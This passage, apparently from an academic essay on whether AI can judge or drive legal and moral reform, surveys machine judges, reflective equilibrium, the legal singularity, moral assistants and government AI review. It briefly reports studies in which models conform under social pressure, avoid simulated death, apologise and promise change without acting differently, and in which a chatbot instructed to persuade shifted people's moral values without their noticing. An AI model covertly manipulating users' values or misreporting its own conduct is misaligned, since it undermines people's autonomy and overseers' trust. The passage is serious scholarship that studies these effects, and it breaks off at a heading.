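An opponent of Delacroix and van Grunsven could say that feelings and encounters matter only because they lead to better decisions. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, offers an argument that does not depend on the quality of decisions. He imagines two creatures that can predict every word a human judge would write: a Martian that uses the positions of physical particles, and a "syntax monster" that uses statistical patterns in earlier texts. People then appoint both as judges.

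The Martian and the monster each order Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the Martian can answer only that certain particles were in certain places, and the monster only that certain characters tend to follow others. Neither answer is an attempt to show that Tom ought to pay, so he could reasonably laugh and leave. He could do the same if a human judge's only explanation for the order was that she had missed lunch.

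Ebrahimi Afrouzi's premises are these:

1. A legal decision should rest on a normative reason, meaning one that at least tries to show why the result ought to follow.
2. Data-driven AI bases its outputs on correlations, however accurate it becomes.
3. A correlation is not a normative reason, even when it predicts the right result.

He concludes that such systems cannot make valid decisions in any legal system worth having. His standard is low enough that even a human judge who mechanically applies a bad rule meets it, because a rule is at least the right kind of reason. He accepts that machines could replace people in some jobs, such as economists who forecast markets, because nobody expects a forecast to justify anything.

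Volokh would accept a machine judge that wrote good enough opinions. Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects that the machine's written reasons did not produce its decision, any more than a bystander's reasons made up afterwards would have. He adds that in many cases no outcome is clearly right beforehand, and that in these cases an outcome is right partly because the court reached it by weighing reasons. His objection is therefore especially serious for decisions that change the law, where existing rules offer the least support for any one result.

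The argument depends on whether a machine bases its decisions only on correlations. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that an AI judge would only predict what people would decide or approve. This describes a model trained on outcomes very well. It describes a language model that works through a legal argument before answering less completely, especially if training rewarded steps that pass an automatic check rather than steps that resemble human writing.

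A researcher could test whether a model's stated reason affects its decision. If the stated reason for granting a claim is that the worker complained in time, the researcher can change only the date of the complaint and see whether the decision changes. A single test proves little, since a model's written reasoning sometimes does not reflect what drove its answer. But if its decisions followed the stated rule across many such changes, the rule would help explain them the way a rule explains a human judge's decisions.

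Ebrahimi Afrouzi would probably say that correlations still underlie an algorithm's output. Yet he rejects the similar objection that neurons underlie a judge's reasoning. He holds that conscious human reasoning does not reduce to the activity of neurons, but that an algorithm does reduce to the activity of its circuits. He cites a consensus among philosophers for the claim about people, but much of his conclusion depends on the contrast between people and algorithms, which he does not argue for in detail. He also admits that juries are a problem for his view, since they decide serious cases and never explain their decisions.

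He allows that a machine might be conscious and understand every word it writes. His argument is therefore about the basis of a decision and has no bearing on whether a machine could want to change the law.

### Whether moral judgment needs a mind

Davis (2019), in *Artificial Wisdom?*, makes a claim that would rule out much more. He argues that legal practice sometimes requires moral judgment, that moral judgment requires a first-person perspective, and that AI cannot have one. By a first-person perspective he means the standpoint of a conscious subject who makes choices. If all three premises are true, people will keep a role in law at least as large as that of moral judgment. Davis presents this as the beginnings of an argument, not a proof.

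He briefly supports the claim about legal practice by showing that even philosophers who exclude morality from the law accept it. Joseph Raz, for instance, points out that a British court must sometimes apply Polish law, but this does not make it part of British law. Judges may likewise have to apply moral standards that are not part of the law. Many of these philosophers also agree that judges may need moral judgment when they make new law.

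The link between moral judgment and a first-person perspective is more disputed. Like Kerr, Davis relies on the gap between what is and what ought to be, which he traces to David Hume. He pictures facts and values as lines at right angles, so a machine could advance without limit along the line of facts without moving along the line of values. It could find the best means to a goal, but someone with a point of view would have to choose the goal.

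In his earlier article, Davis considered how a machine might acquire values anyway. Programmers could give it general principles, but philosophers do not agree on any. Programmers could also give it examples of right and wrong decisions, but people would have to judge the examples. Or the machine could predict people's moral judgments from past rulings, but those rulings mix moral reasons with prudence and prejudice, and separating them takes judgment that the machine lacks. If machines replaced all human judges, he adds, the old rulings would also become less relevant to new cases each year.

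These points show that a machine needs human judgments to start from, but so does a child. Davis would have to show that a machine could never use what it had learned to criticize its teachers, as people sometimes do. He argues that new facts may require moral judgments that the old data do not contain. Human judges have the same problem, and they usually handle it by extending principles they already hold.

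Davis's claim that AI cannot have a first-person perspective is his weakest. He observes that the best scientific accounts of consciousness, free will and the self do not fit the inner experience of making a decision. Because AI seems to be a product of science, he suspects that it lacks this experience. But scientists describe human brains in the same terms, and people still have the experience, so a gap in the scientific account is weak evidence about which things have minds.

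Davis mentions another argument that doesn't depend on consciousness alone. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson hold that in a democracy, anyone who judges others must also be liable to judgment under the same law. A judge who sends someone to prison should be able to think that she might have been the defendant. This principle concerns who has the authority to impose a decision, so a machine that could never be a defendant might still notice that a law was unjust, but on this view it should not be the one to strike the law down.

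### Outsiders, arguments and as-if stakes

One reply to the whole view is that many reformers were not victims of the wrong they opposed. Woolman was never enslaved, most of the Britons who petitioned against the slave trade had never seen a slave ship, and campaigners against cruelty to animals do not suffer that cruelty themselves. People can therefore oppose a norm without suffering under it. But Woolman was uneasy, and others felt sympathy or shame. Defenders of the view can therefore retreat to the weaker claim that a reformer has to be open to being affected by something, even if it is only another person's pain.

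Another reply is that an argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, whoever produces it. The merit of Harlan's "color-blind" image did not depend on whether he or Plessy's lawyer had thought of it. If a language model had drafted the case against segregation, readers could have checked it in the same way. This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that a machine could contribute a moral argument, but it does not address Ebrahimi Afrouzi's question about what a binding decision is based on.

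Some reasons, however, depend on the speaker. Carmita Wood's account of what her professor did was evidence because it had happened to her. Anderson treats the refusal of people bound by a rule as similar evidence. A model can repeat or summarize such testimony, but its own objection to a rule adds no evidence of this kind unless the rule affects it.

A recent proposal bears on whether language models can be dissatisfied. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, study how norms might form in groups of language models. They say an agent has a stake in something if it acts differently when that thing is affected or threatened. They accept that language models have no biological needs and no interest in their own survival. But a model can still act as though something mattered to it, which they call an "as-if" stake. Some of these stakes come from a model's instructions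 and disappear with them, while others come from training and persist across conversations.

Their main evidence comes from experiments on conformity. Zhu and colleagues gave models questions they could answer correctly alone, then showed them several invented participants who all gave the same wrong answer. The models often switched to it. They may only have treated the majority as a source of information. Bito and colleagues therefore used questions with no correct answer, and had each model vote in a simulated meeting after hearing the others argue for the opposite choice. The models conformed more when the ballot carried names or when the vote would count in a performance review. Five of the six models responded to this kind of social pressure, although nobody had told them to care about their reputation.

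Another experiment came closer to testing self-preservation. Models in a simulated world learned only that they would die if their energy fell below zero. When a task required crossing a deadly zone, several models, including GPT-4o, carried it out only 33% of the time. Anagnou and Salge consider this evidence weaker. They suggest that the models had learned from human writing to associate death with things to avoid, rather than having a survival instinct.

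If as-if stakes are real in this behavioral sense, a machine could have something that functions as a motive. It might raise an objection unprompted and keep raising it under pressure. So far, though, the best-supported stake is in agreeing with the group, which favors the status quo. A model that changes its vote because its name is on the ballot behaves like the clerks who kept writing bills of sale, not like Woolman. Training models to follow instructions reduced conformity, sharply in some and slightly in others. A developer might be able to train a model to stand by unpopular judgments, but the developer would then have decided which judgments it should defend.

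Anagnou and Salge also warn that models may apologize and promise to change without acting differently. Researchers looking for dissatisfaction would have the same problem. A model that calls a rule unjust has shown some ability to judge it, but to find evidence of a motive, researchers would have to observe what the model does when nobody asks for its opinion, and whether it persists when objecting makes its assigned task harder.

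### What a judge needs and what a campaigner needs

Davis's argument is the only one here that would rule out moral judgment by machines, and it depends on an unsettled claim about consciousness. Delacroix and van Grunsven are more persuasive about what makes people reconsider a norm. A capable model with Carmita Wood's full story might have answered yes if asked in 1974 whether she deserved unemployment benefits. But a system that had only her form would have needed something to prompt it to find out what "personal reasons" meant.

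A missing motive matters more in some jobs than in others. Courts wait for someone to bring a case, so a judge can take part in a reform without having set out to achieve one. The justices in *Brown* had to answer a question that other people had spent two decades preparing. The serious objection to a machine in their position would be Ebrahimi Afrouzi's, that its ruling might not rest on the reasons it gave. Charles Hamilton Houston, by contrast, had to decide that segregation was worth attacking, choose where to begin, and continue after defeats. No court or client's file would have prompted a machine to do the same.

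## The view that the record contains its own criticism

Charles Hamilton Houston explained in print why he was attacking segregation. His articles, Harlan's dissent in *Plessy* and the petitions of British abolitionists are the kind of writing developers use to train language models. Even if a model cannot be dissatisfied, it has learned from people who were, and on this view their writing gives it enough material to produce reform.

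In the example of 100 similar claims, a system trained on outcomes learns only that the court refused 90 and granted 10. A full record would also contain the losing claimants' arguments, any dissents, and the court's statements about whom the law protects. Someone who read all of it could conclude that the refusals were wrong, even if no earlier majority had.

On July 5, 1852, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, gave a speech in Rochester, New York. He praised the men who signed the Declaration of Independence, then asked what their liberty meant to a slave. He condemned slavery with principles that Americans had celebrated the day before.

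### Criticism from within

Douglass was practicing immanent criticism. A common objection to this method is that it ties people to the status quo, because someone who only interprets a morality can work only with what already exists. In *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, the political theorist Michael Walzer (1985) answers that what exists includes both people's conduct and the justifications they give for it in laws, stories and ceremonies. These justifications set standards that people often fail to meet.

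Walzer takes his explanation from Karl Marx and the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. A ruling class cannot justify its power by saying that it alone benefits, so it claims to act for everyone. To be believed, it has to concede something to the people it rules, and critics can later use that concession. Walzer's example is equality, which to the French revolutionaries meant equality before the law and careers open to talent. Anatole France mocked this as an equal freedom to sleep under the bridges of Paris. But the word also had broader meanings that attracted the poor, and radicals later used those meanings to condemn capitalism. Walzer concludes that moral progress has less to do with new principles than with applying old ones to people they had left out.

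Walzer contrasts his approach with that of Michael Oakeshott, who wanted to draw only on traditions of behavior and everyday arrangements, without general concepts such as liberty. A model trained on outcomes has roughly the materials Oakeshott wanted to use, while a language model also has the general concepts that Walzer draws on.

However, Walzer denies that the best interpretation of a morality is the sum of everyone's interpretations, just as the best reading of a poem is not a summary of what its readers think. A model that reports the average of what people have written about equality only summarizes their opinions. He also wonders why a perfectly detached observer would criticize anything instead of just watching. His typical critic argues with fellow citizens about their shared society. His theory therefore supports using the record for criticism, but gives little reason to expect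 a machine to initiate it.

### Making principles and judgments fit

John Rawls described a more systematic method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with her considered judgments, the moral judgments she makes when she is calm and informed and has nothing to gain. She then looks for principles that account for them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever she is less sure of, checks what else the change affects, and continues until her principles and judgments fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. He thought any judgment might need revision, though people can be confident of some, such as that religious intolerance is unjust. In a wider version, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them, so that she does more than make her existing opinions consistent.

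Reflective equilibrium resembles fitting a function to data, as does Dworkin's search for principles that fit past decisions. But an algorithm trained on the 100 claims treats each recorded outcome as correct and adjusts the function to match, whereas someone using Rawls's method may decide that some of the outcomes were mistakes. A scientist who threw out measurements because they contradicted her theory would be cheating, but in ethics it can be legitimate to reject a judgment that conflicts with a principle, because the judgment may be wrong too.

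### Votes for taxpayers

In 1867 the British Parliament debated a bill to let many more men vote. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, then a member of the House of Commons, proposed replacing the word "man" with "person". He appealed to the maxim that taxation and representation go together. His case can serve to show the method in four steps:

1. State a principle that people already profess. Here, those who pay taxes should have a vote for the body that imposes them.
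2. List the accepted exceptions. In 1867 they included peers, foreigners, children who owned property, and women.
3. Write down the reason for each exception as a general rule. Peers already sat in the House of Lords, foreigners owed allegiance to another country, and children could not yet judge public affairs but would vote later.
4. Apply each rule to other people, and see whether anyone accepts the results.

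The reasons for excluding peers, foreigners and children hold up fairly well. Those for excluding women do not:

| Reason for excluding women | Another case | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Their husbands vote on their behalf | Widows and single women pay taxes | The reason doesn't cover all women |
| They cannot fight for the country | Men too old or ill to fight can vote | It would exclude some men |
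| They know too little about politics | Men who cannot read can vote | It would exclude some men |
| Voting would distract them from their duties | Men with long working hours can vote | It would exclude some men |

Mill's amendment lost, with 73 votes in favor. Women in Britain did not get the vote on the same terms as men until 1928, so a good argument was available for six decades before Parliament fully acted on it.

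A current language model can carry out all four steps if a user asks, because they consist of finding, summarizing and comparing things that people have written. It could also work on a larger scale than Mill could, by going through every exception in a country's election law and listing those whose stated reasons fail. This is useful because people seldom examine exceptions that everyone accepts. But somebody first has to decide which principle is worth examining. The four steps only expose an inconsistency, so somebody also has to decide how to remove it.

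### Giving up the ideal instead

People can remove an inconsistency by dropping the principle and keeping the exception. In March 1861 Alexander Stephens, vice president of the Confederacy, said that Thomas Jefferson and most leading statesmen of his time had believed slavery to be wrong in principle. Stephens said they were mistaken because they assumed the races were equal, and that the new government rested on the opposite idea. He had noticed the same contradiction as Douglass but resolved it by rejecting equality. Mill's opponents could likewise have denied that Parliament owed taxpayers a vote, and Mill himself considered the vote a trust, not a right.

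Rawls's method, reflective equilibrium, offers a partial answer. Stephens needed false beliefs about black people to make his position coherent, and someone who weighed the evidence against those beliefs would have had to abandon the position. But a person could know all the facts and not care about outsiders, and his judgments might still be consistent with one another. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that reflective equilibrium may only rearrange prejudices.

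A model's starting judgments come from its training text and from the raters its developer chose. Siding with Douglass today is weak evidence that a model can reform anything, because almost everyone now agrees with him. A harder test would use a practice that most people still accept, but then nobody could score the answer by checking it against current opinion.

### Asking machines to go further

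Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, want systems that can find inconsistencies in ethical views and systems that can produce original moral philosophy. They call this proposed research field "value clarification". They note that moral attitudes have changed on many issues within a few decades, so humanity's moral development is probably incomplete, and people may be tolerating a moral catastrophe without knowing it. They are especially worried about lock-in. If powerful AI arrives and people do not stop to reconsider their values, the AI could spread whatever values exist at the time far into the future.

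Value clarification relies on argument, whereas the ProgressGym project looks for moral trends in historical texts. A philosopher can check a charge of inconsistency by comparing the two statements, but has no comparable test for an original insight. This is one reason why success in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, may not carry over to ethics. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that a successful system might write seminal philosophy papers, but people would have to decide which papers were seminal.

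In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want under better conditions. He gave the example of someone who wants a diamond that is in box B but wrongly thinks it is in box A. She will choose box A, but in another sense she wants box B. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains that the AI would predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wish they were. It would make this prediction for humanity as a whole and find the desires that converge.

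The boxes example makes the proposal look easier than it is, because one fact settles which box to choose. Some moral disagreements are like this. Many people opposed emancipation because they expected the economy to collapse, and better information might have changed their minds. But a planter could know every relevant fact and still care more about his income than about the people he enslaved. If he wished to be a good Christian, for example, it might help to ask what he would want if he were more like the person he wished to be. This would be a private form of immanent criticism. Nobody has shown how to calculate what people would want under these conditions, or that different people's wishes would converge.

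In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom discusses a machine that would be guided by its understanding of moral rightness rather than by people's wishes. One reason he gives for this approach is that people's present moral beliefs may be badly wrong. But he recognizes that there may be no moral truth for the machine to find, or that acting on it may require sacrifices nobody would accept. He therefore also considers a weaker instruction, to do what people's extrapolated wishes favor as long as it is morally permissible.

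Walzer retells a story from the Talmud that suggests an objection to leaving moral questions to such a machine. Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with all his colleagues about a point of law. He calls for miracles to support him, and finally a voice from heaven declares that he is right. Rabbi Joshua replies, "It is not in heaven!" Walzer agrees with Rabbi Joshua, because people would still have to argue about the meaning of even a true revelation. The objection applies to a machine that only announces conclusions. A machine that gave reasons people could examine would be more like another rabbi in the argument.

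### Opinions that persuade

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Eugene Volokh (2019) extends his defense of machine judges to the courts that develop the law. His machine would write the most persuasive argument it could for each possible result, then adopt the result with the best argument. A panel of experts would decide whether the machine was good enough by comparing its opinions with those of perhaps ten average candidates for the job, without knowing which were the machine's.

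Unlike a score for predicting outcomes, this test does not automatically favor the majority of past decisions. A machine could have adopted Harlan's reasoning in *Plessy* if the evaluators found it more persuasive. But a panel of leading lawyers in 1896 would probably have preferred the majority's opinion, as almost all the justices did.

Volokh accepts that evaluators have different philosophies. He expects politicians to choose among rival machines, much as they choose judges now. He suggests that the panel members who pick each replacement machine could serve staggered 18-year terms. New values would then enter the law mainly through the panel, so the pace of reform would depend on how quickly its human members changed their minds or left.

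Developing the law also requires predicting what a new rule will do. Volokh concedes that a machine's predictions might impress the panel only because the panel makes the same mistakes. He replies that people choose human judges in the same flawed way.

Volokh points out that most of the Supreme Court's work is less divisive than its reputation suggests, since about half of its decisions are unanimous. For the most controversial questions, such as abortion or gun rights, he would let a human council review the machine's decisions. Its members could be chosen for wisdom and moral character instead of legal skill. He imagines that the machine would still do 90% of a chief justice's job. But *Brown* would very likely have been in the other 10%, so a court system that followed his plan might leave its greatest reforms to people.

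### The legal singularity

The Canadian law professor and entrepreneur Benjamin Alarie expects machines to remove nearly all uncertainty from the law. In a 2016 article, he called this state the "legal singularity". People might still disagree about the facts, but once those were established, the legal consequences would be clear. The article's abstract opens with Holmes's forecast that the future would belong to "the man of statistics and the master of economics".

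Alarie developed the idea with Abdi Aidid in a 2023 book. In *The Legal Singularity*, a University of Toronto feature about the book, Alarie explains that people often go to court because they disagree about how the law applies, even when they agree about what happened. *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026), which criticizes the book, summarizes its argument that legal uncertainty causes injustice because powerful people exploit unclear rules and ordinary people cannot afford advice about them. Aidid and Alarie's own models predict outcomes under one doctrine of American tax law with more than 90% accuracy. In *Superjustice*, Becher aims more broadly to replace one-size-fits-all law with a system that responds to people's circumstances.

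Aidid and Alarie are especially confident that the record is enough. They say that computational law works with established rules and facts, the same materials as ordinary legal reasoning. However, Houston and Marshall were trying to change an established rule.

Deakin and Markou (2020) object in *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity* that Alarie's vision treats judgments as outputs of fixed rules "in a societal vacuum". Their example is the distinction between employees and independent contractors, which affects people's taxes and workplace rights. Economic and political pressures shaped this distinction over time. If a program applied it automatically, people would be less likely to notice the political choices it contains.

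Drawing on his earlier work with Deakin, Markou also distinguishes between two things courts do. They correct past errors through appeals and repeated lawsuits, which machine learning can imitate. They also stretch existing legal language to cover new facts, and this sometimes breaks with precedent. Markou argues that being good at the first task does not make a model capable of the second. He quotes Reuben Binns, who observes that one new precedent can displace an old one everywhere, while one new example barely changes a trained model.

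The distinction works well against outcome predictors. It is less convincing against language models, which can apply old legal terms to facts that no court has considered. A developer can also give a model a new precedent to read, without waiting for thousands of examples. The model's interpretation may still be poor, and it changes nothing until someone with authority adopts it.

Deakin and Markou also defend legal uncertainty because it gives legal categories room to adapt. Markou reports that Aidid and Alarie find this callous toward litigants, whose lives and property are at stake while courts experiment. They have a point, since Lloyd Gaines won his case against Missouri but never attended its law school. A perfect predictor of human courts would even have helped Gaines, because he would have known in advance that he would win. But if people stopped litigating because they already knew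 the outcome, courts would make fewer and fewer of the new decisions that the predictor is meant to predict.

*Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?* (Weber 2020) distinguishes two reasons for wanting predictable law. The first, which Weber traces to Thomas Hobbes, is that it lets people plan their lives. The second, from John Locke, is that known and intelligible laws protect people from arbitrary power, because people can demand reasons and object to them. Alarie has described the legal singularity as a legal system "beyond the complete understanding of any person". Such a system might give people Hobbes's benefit but not Locke's. It would also make immanent criticism much harder, since nobody can test the reason for an exception without knowing it.

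### What people did not write down

In Deakin and Markou's summary, Jennifer Cobbe argues that law reflects the interests of the legislators, lawyers and judges who make it. She argues that it has mostly protected wealth and established power, so a system that made the law more efficient could make it better at excluding people. Other writing has a similar bias. The United States had nearly four million enslaved people in 1860, and several Southern states had made it a crime to teach them to read. Slaveholders left far more letters, account books and newspaper articles per person than the people they enslaved did.

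One reply draws on Walzer's argument about concessions. If rulers have to promise something to the people they rule, even a record written by the powerful will contain standards for judging them. This is plausible for French workers, whose support the middle classes needed, but weaker where the powerful could do without consent. Slaveholders wrote mainly to persuade other white people, not the people they enslaved, and farm animals' consent has never been needed. Critics can still argue from general principles on behalf of either group, but they will find few promises made to it.

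Some reforms also needed a concept that no text contained. Carmita Wood's is a hard case for the view, because women had left so much of the experience unwritten. The record held more in the case of genocide. In 1941 Winston Churchill said of German massacres that the world faced "a crime without a name". The lawyer Raphael Lemkin named it "genocide" in 1944. By his own account, he had begun in the 1920s with a question about the trial of an Armenian who had killed Talat Pasha, a former Ottoman leader responsible for the mass killing of Armenians. Lemkin asked his professor why it was a crime to kill one man but not for a government to kill a million of its own people. The professor answered that states are sovereign, and compared them to a farmer who may kill his own chickens.

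Lemkin had found an exception to the law against murder and asked why it existed, and the reason was bad. A model trained on the texts of the 1920s might have found the same exception if someone had asked it to look for one. Lemkin first proposed an international law against such crimes in 1933, and the United Nations adopted a convention against genocide in 1948.

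## The view that machines should assist human reformers

A language model might have found Lemkin's exception to the law against murder, but only if someone had asked it to look. Some philosophers and lawyers favor this division of labor, in which people keep the moral judgment and the authority to change a norm, while systems supply evidence, counter-arguments and reminders of what people have overlooked.

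This view avoids two earlier difficulties. A person is already dissatisfied, so the system does not have to be, and its reasons do not have to justify a ruling that a person makes. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, have roughly this kind of assistance in mind when they list moral progress among the possible benefits of AI. They also mention a more ambitious idea, in which people state what an institution should achieve and a system searches for a design that achieves it. This would help reformers who already know what they want.

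### Questions instead of answers

The best-known design for a moral assistant is modeled on Socrates, who questioned people about virtue until they found the faults in their own answers. The philosopher Francisco Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* develops a version of a conversational program he first devised with Jan Deckers. In rival proposals, users rank their values and a program recommends the decision that fits the ranking. Lara and Deckers object that these users need not understand how their values lead to the decision, and have little reason to question those values.

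Their assistant asks users questions about their proposed answer to a moral problem, and users decide whether to revise that answer. The program does not start from a list of values. It checks factual claims, points out ambiguous words and errors of logic, and tells users when their view departs from common opinion or from the main positions in ethics. It also warns them if they are too tired or hungry to think well, and advises them on how to carry out what they decide.

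The questions are simple, but some would have been useful in the history of reform. One is whether the user realizes that two of her claims contradict each other. Condorcet might have needed that question when he demanded immediate rights for women but slow emancipation for slaves. Another is what the user means by a word. An assistant without the concept of sexual harassment could still have asked the official who read Wood's form what "personal reasons" meant, and he might have called her to find out.

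Critics doubt that such a program can be neutral. *AI Moral Enhancement* notes that testing whether a judgment is ethically plausible already brings in moral content, although Lara and Deckers want the program to present it neutrally. The choice of questions also matters, because a program that asked a planter about the cost of emancipation would have led him in a different direction from one that asked what his slaves wanted.

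A designer cannot assume that a system will leave people's opinions unchanged just because it was told not to argue. In an experiment reported in *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked aloud with a language model about the merits of feminism. The model took one side in one version, took the opposite side in another, and had no position to defend in a third. Opinions moved in a pro-feminist direction in the third version too. Simply thinking about the subject may have caused some of the change, and a different topic might give a different result.

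Another doubt is whether users would become better at moral reasoning or only seem better while using the program. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks it is easier to use AI to act as if one had a special form of intelligence than to be truly enhanced by it. Researchers could test this by giving people the assistant for several months, then taking it away and checking whether they still noticed contradictions in their own views.

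Lara and Deckers admit that their assistant mainly improves knowledge and reasoning, and that a person may see what is right and still not do it. They hope good arguments will move some people, and that virtual reality could help them imagine how their actions affect strangers. On the view that people supply the motive, failing to act on what one knows is right is a smaller problem for someone who is already dissatisfied and wants to make a better case.

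### Tools that unsettle their users

A Socratic assistant helps only those who choose to consult it. Delacroix wants to reach professionals who have stopped asking moral questions, and proposes that decision-support systems regularly jolt them out of "moral torpor".

She suggests two ways of doing this. The first is to have users keep checking and correcting what a system has learned, so that they remain responsible for its values. The second is to interrupt them occasionally with an emotionally charged scenario, or a short video that shows a situation from another person's point of view. In her view, professionals' ethical lapses mostly come from missing something only distantly connected to the question in front of them. For example, a doctor may overlook the vulnerability of a patient's relative, and a lawyer working on a merger may not think about the people who live near the factory.

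Delacroix made this design proposal in 2018 and did not test it. Its main weakness follows from her own account of habit, since people who see a disturbing video every Friday will probably get used to it. The designer also has to know what users are overlooking. In 1950, the designer of such a tool for Southern judges could have shown them a day in a segregated school, but only if she already thought segregation was worth questioning.

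One response is to involve more people in the design. Van Grunsven discusses Hildebrandt's idea of "agonistic" development, in which developers look for disagreement at every stage and take account of the people their system will affect. These people are more likely than the developers to know what professionals miss. But the approach would miss people who, like Wood, had no name yet for their complaint, unless developers also collected stories that fit none of their categories.

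Van Grunsven is mostly pessimistic about AI in courts but suggests that it might serve judges as a "debiasing sparring partner". A judge would write down the reasons for a discretionary decision, and a program would compare the decision with known patterns of error and flag a possible failure to see someone justly. People could then debate the decision. Such a program might have flagged how rarely disabled workers won cases under the Americans with Disabilities Act, but not if it had learned what was normal from those rulings.

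Some evidence suggests that AI opponents can widen a discussion. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), a study of learners who discussed moral dilemmas with AI teammates, reports that supportive teammates raised the share of claims that came with grounds and qualifications. Contrarian teammates led groups to express a wider range of moral perspectives, particularly about care and fairness, without making their reasoning worse. Few participants changed their decisions, and their initial position predicted most of the changes. The wider range of perspectives is close to the benefit that proponents of the assisting view expect, though widening a classroom discussion falls far short of changing a norm.

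### Auditing judges for inconsistency

Statistical audits give reformers evidence that no single case can provide. The usual method is to train a model to predict decisions and then check which facts its predictions depend on. If the model can predict a ruling from facts that should not matter, or before the judge has heard the case, something may be wrong with the judging.

American asylum cases suit this method because courts assign them to judges at random. Economists analyzed about half a million decisions by 441 judges, who on average granted about 35% of claims. Always predicting refusal would therefore be right about 65% of the time. A model given only the judge, the court, the applicant's nationality and the date the case opened was right 78% of the time. Adding everything recorded by the end of the case raised this to only 82%.

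Some of this predictability has an innocent explanation. Nationality may rightly settle many claims when the applicant's country is at war, and the data omit much of what applicants say at hearings. The influence of the judge's identity is harder to justify. Judges who rarely granted asylum were among the most predictable, and they also held fewer hearings per case than judges with moderate grant rates, which suggests that some of them had made up their minds early.

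Smaller effects are more embarrassing. A judge who had just granted asylum was one to two percentage points less likely to grant the next claim, perhaps because a run of similar decisions felt wrong. The grant rate was 3.7 percentage points higher after the local football team won than after it lost, though the football effect essentially disappeared when the applicant had a lawyer. An audit can thus reveal both a fault and a possible remedy, which here would be to provide lawyers for more applicants.

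Audits help most when people already agree on the principle. Hardly anyone thinks, for example, that football results should affect asylum decisions. Audits are less useful against a wrong that courts commit consistently. In 1927 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld school segregation, so comparing the justices' votes would have revealed no inconsistency.

Like immanent criticism, an audit exposes an inconsistency without settling how to remove it. In the example of 100 similar claims, the court could become consistent by granting them all or refusing them all.

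### Governments that use AI to review law

Legislators and officials have begun to use AI to search their own rules for faults. In July 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered what his office called the first such review by an American state. According to his office's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025), an AI tool would scan all of the state's regulations and guidance documents and flag regulations that contradicted a statute, rules that repeated one another, and wording that officials could shorten.

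The state hired the startup Vulcan on a three-month, $150,000 contract (WHRO, 2025). Reeve Bull, who directed the state's Office of Regulatory Management, later wrote that officials had used AI to identify regulations with high costs. By then, he reported, agencies had streamlined more than 35% of their regulatory requirements over four years. But the figure was already 26.8% when the governor announced the pilot, so most of the reduction came before then. These totals do not show how much of the rest was due to AI.

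The tasks in the governor's order differ in how much moral judgment they need. A regulation that contradicts a statute is a fault by the legislature's own standard, and finding one requires careful reading. Deciding that a regulation costs too much also requires a view about what it is worth to the people it protects. Virginia's officials had already taken a general position on this. The Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026) describes fighting overregulation as a major part of the governor's mission and blames red tape for raising the cost of living. Officials therefore used the AI tool for a reform that people had chosen beforehand. A different governor could have used it to find workers whom no safety rule covers.

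The United Arab Emirates has announced a broader plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to connect federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the system will track the daily effects of laws on people and the economy, compare the laws with those abroad, and regularly suggest changes. The government expects it to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. UAE Legislation, a government website, reported that officials later presented the project to AI companies and others as a system for drafting, developing and implementing regulations.

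These statements describe a plan, and the 70% figure is a target. If the system works as planned, it could detect harm that no official was looking for, which goes further than Virginia's search for faulty text. But officials would still choose which effects to measure, and people harmed by a law may have good reasons to stay out of government data. Faster lawmaking also leaves less time for objections.

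The UAE has kept people formally in charge. In December 2026 it issued a decree-law that requires human review of decisions, recommendations and procedures generated by AI. According to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026), the law does not let AI systems take over government authorities' decision-making powers.

### Whether assistance weakens dissent

The main objection to the assisting view is that people may keep the authority to decide but gradually stop using it. Van Grunsven cites the legal scholar Andrea Roth, who uses the term "false humanization" for the belief that any human involvement is a sufficient safeguard. An official can satisfy a requirement for human review by approving whatever the system suggests, without exercising much judgment.

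The objection is more serious when many people rely on the same few systems. Human advisers make different mistakes, so someone who gets bad advice may meet someone who got better advice, but a widely used model can give everyone the same bad advice. Reform usually starts with a few people who disagree with almost everyone else. If John Woolman had consulted an assistant trained on the writing of his time, its advice might have dispelled his unease.

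Current systems are persuasive enough for this to matter. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments that randomly matched people with an AI system or a human persuader, without telling them which it was. The AI was better at changing minds. Lara and Deckers expected people to find a reliable machine more convincing than a human adviser. They saw this as an advantage, but it is one only if the machine's arguments are good.

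Chatbots can change people's moral opinions as well as their political ones. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a scale from one to nine. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient judgment if the rating was above five and a stricter one if it was below. The average rating of acts that people had judged mildly rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. The average for acts they had judged harshly fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that discussed neutral subjects, so they may not have noticed its influence.

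The sample was small, and extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people rate the same thing again. The comparison scenarios are a weak check on this effect because their ratings started near the middle, at 5.4, although Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this effect. The chatbot was also instructed to change people's minds, which a well-designed assistant would not be.

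### The lock-in model

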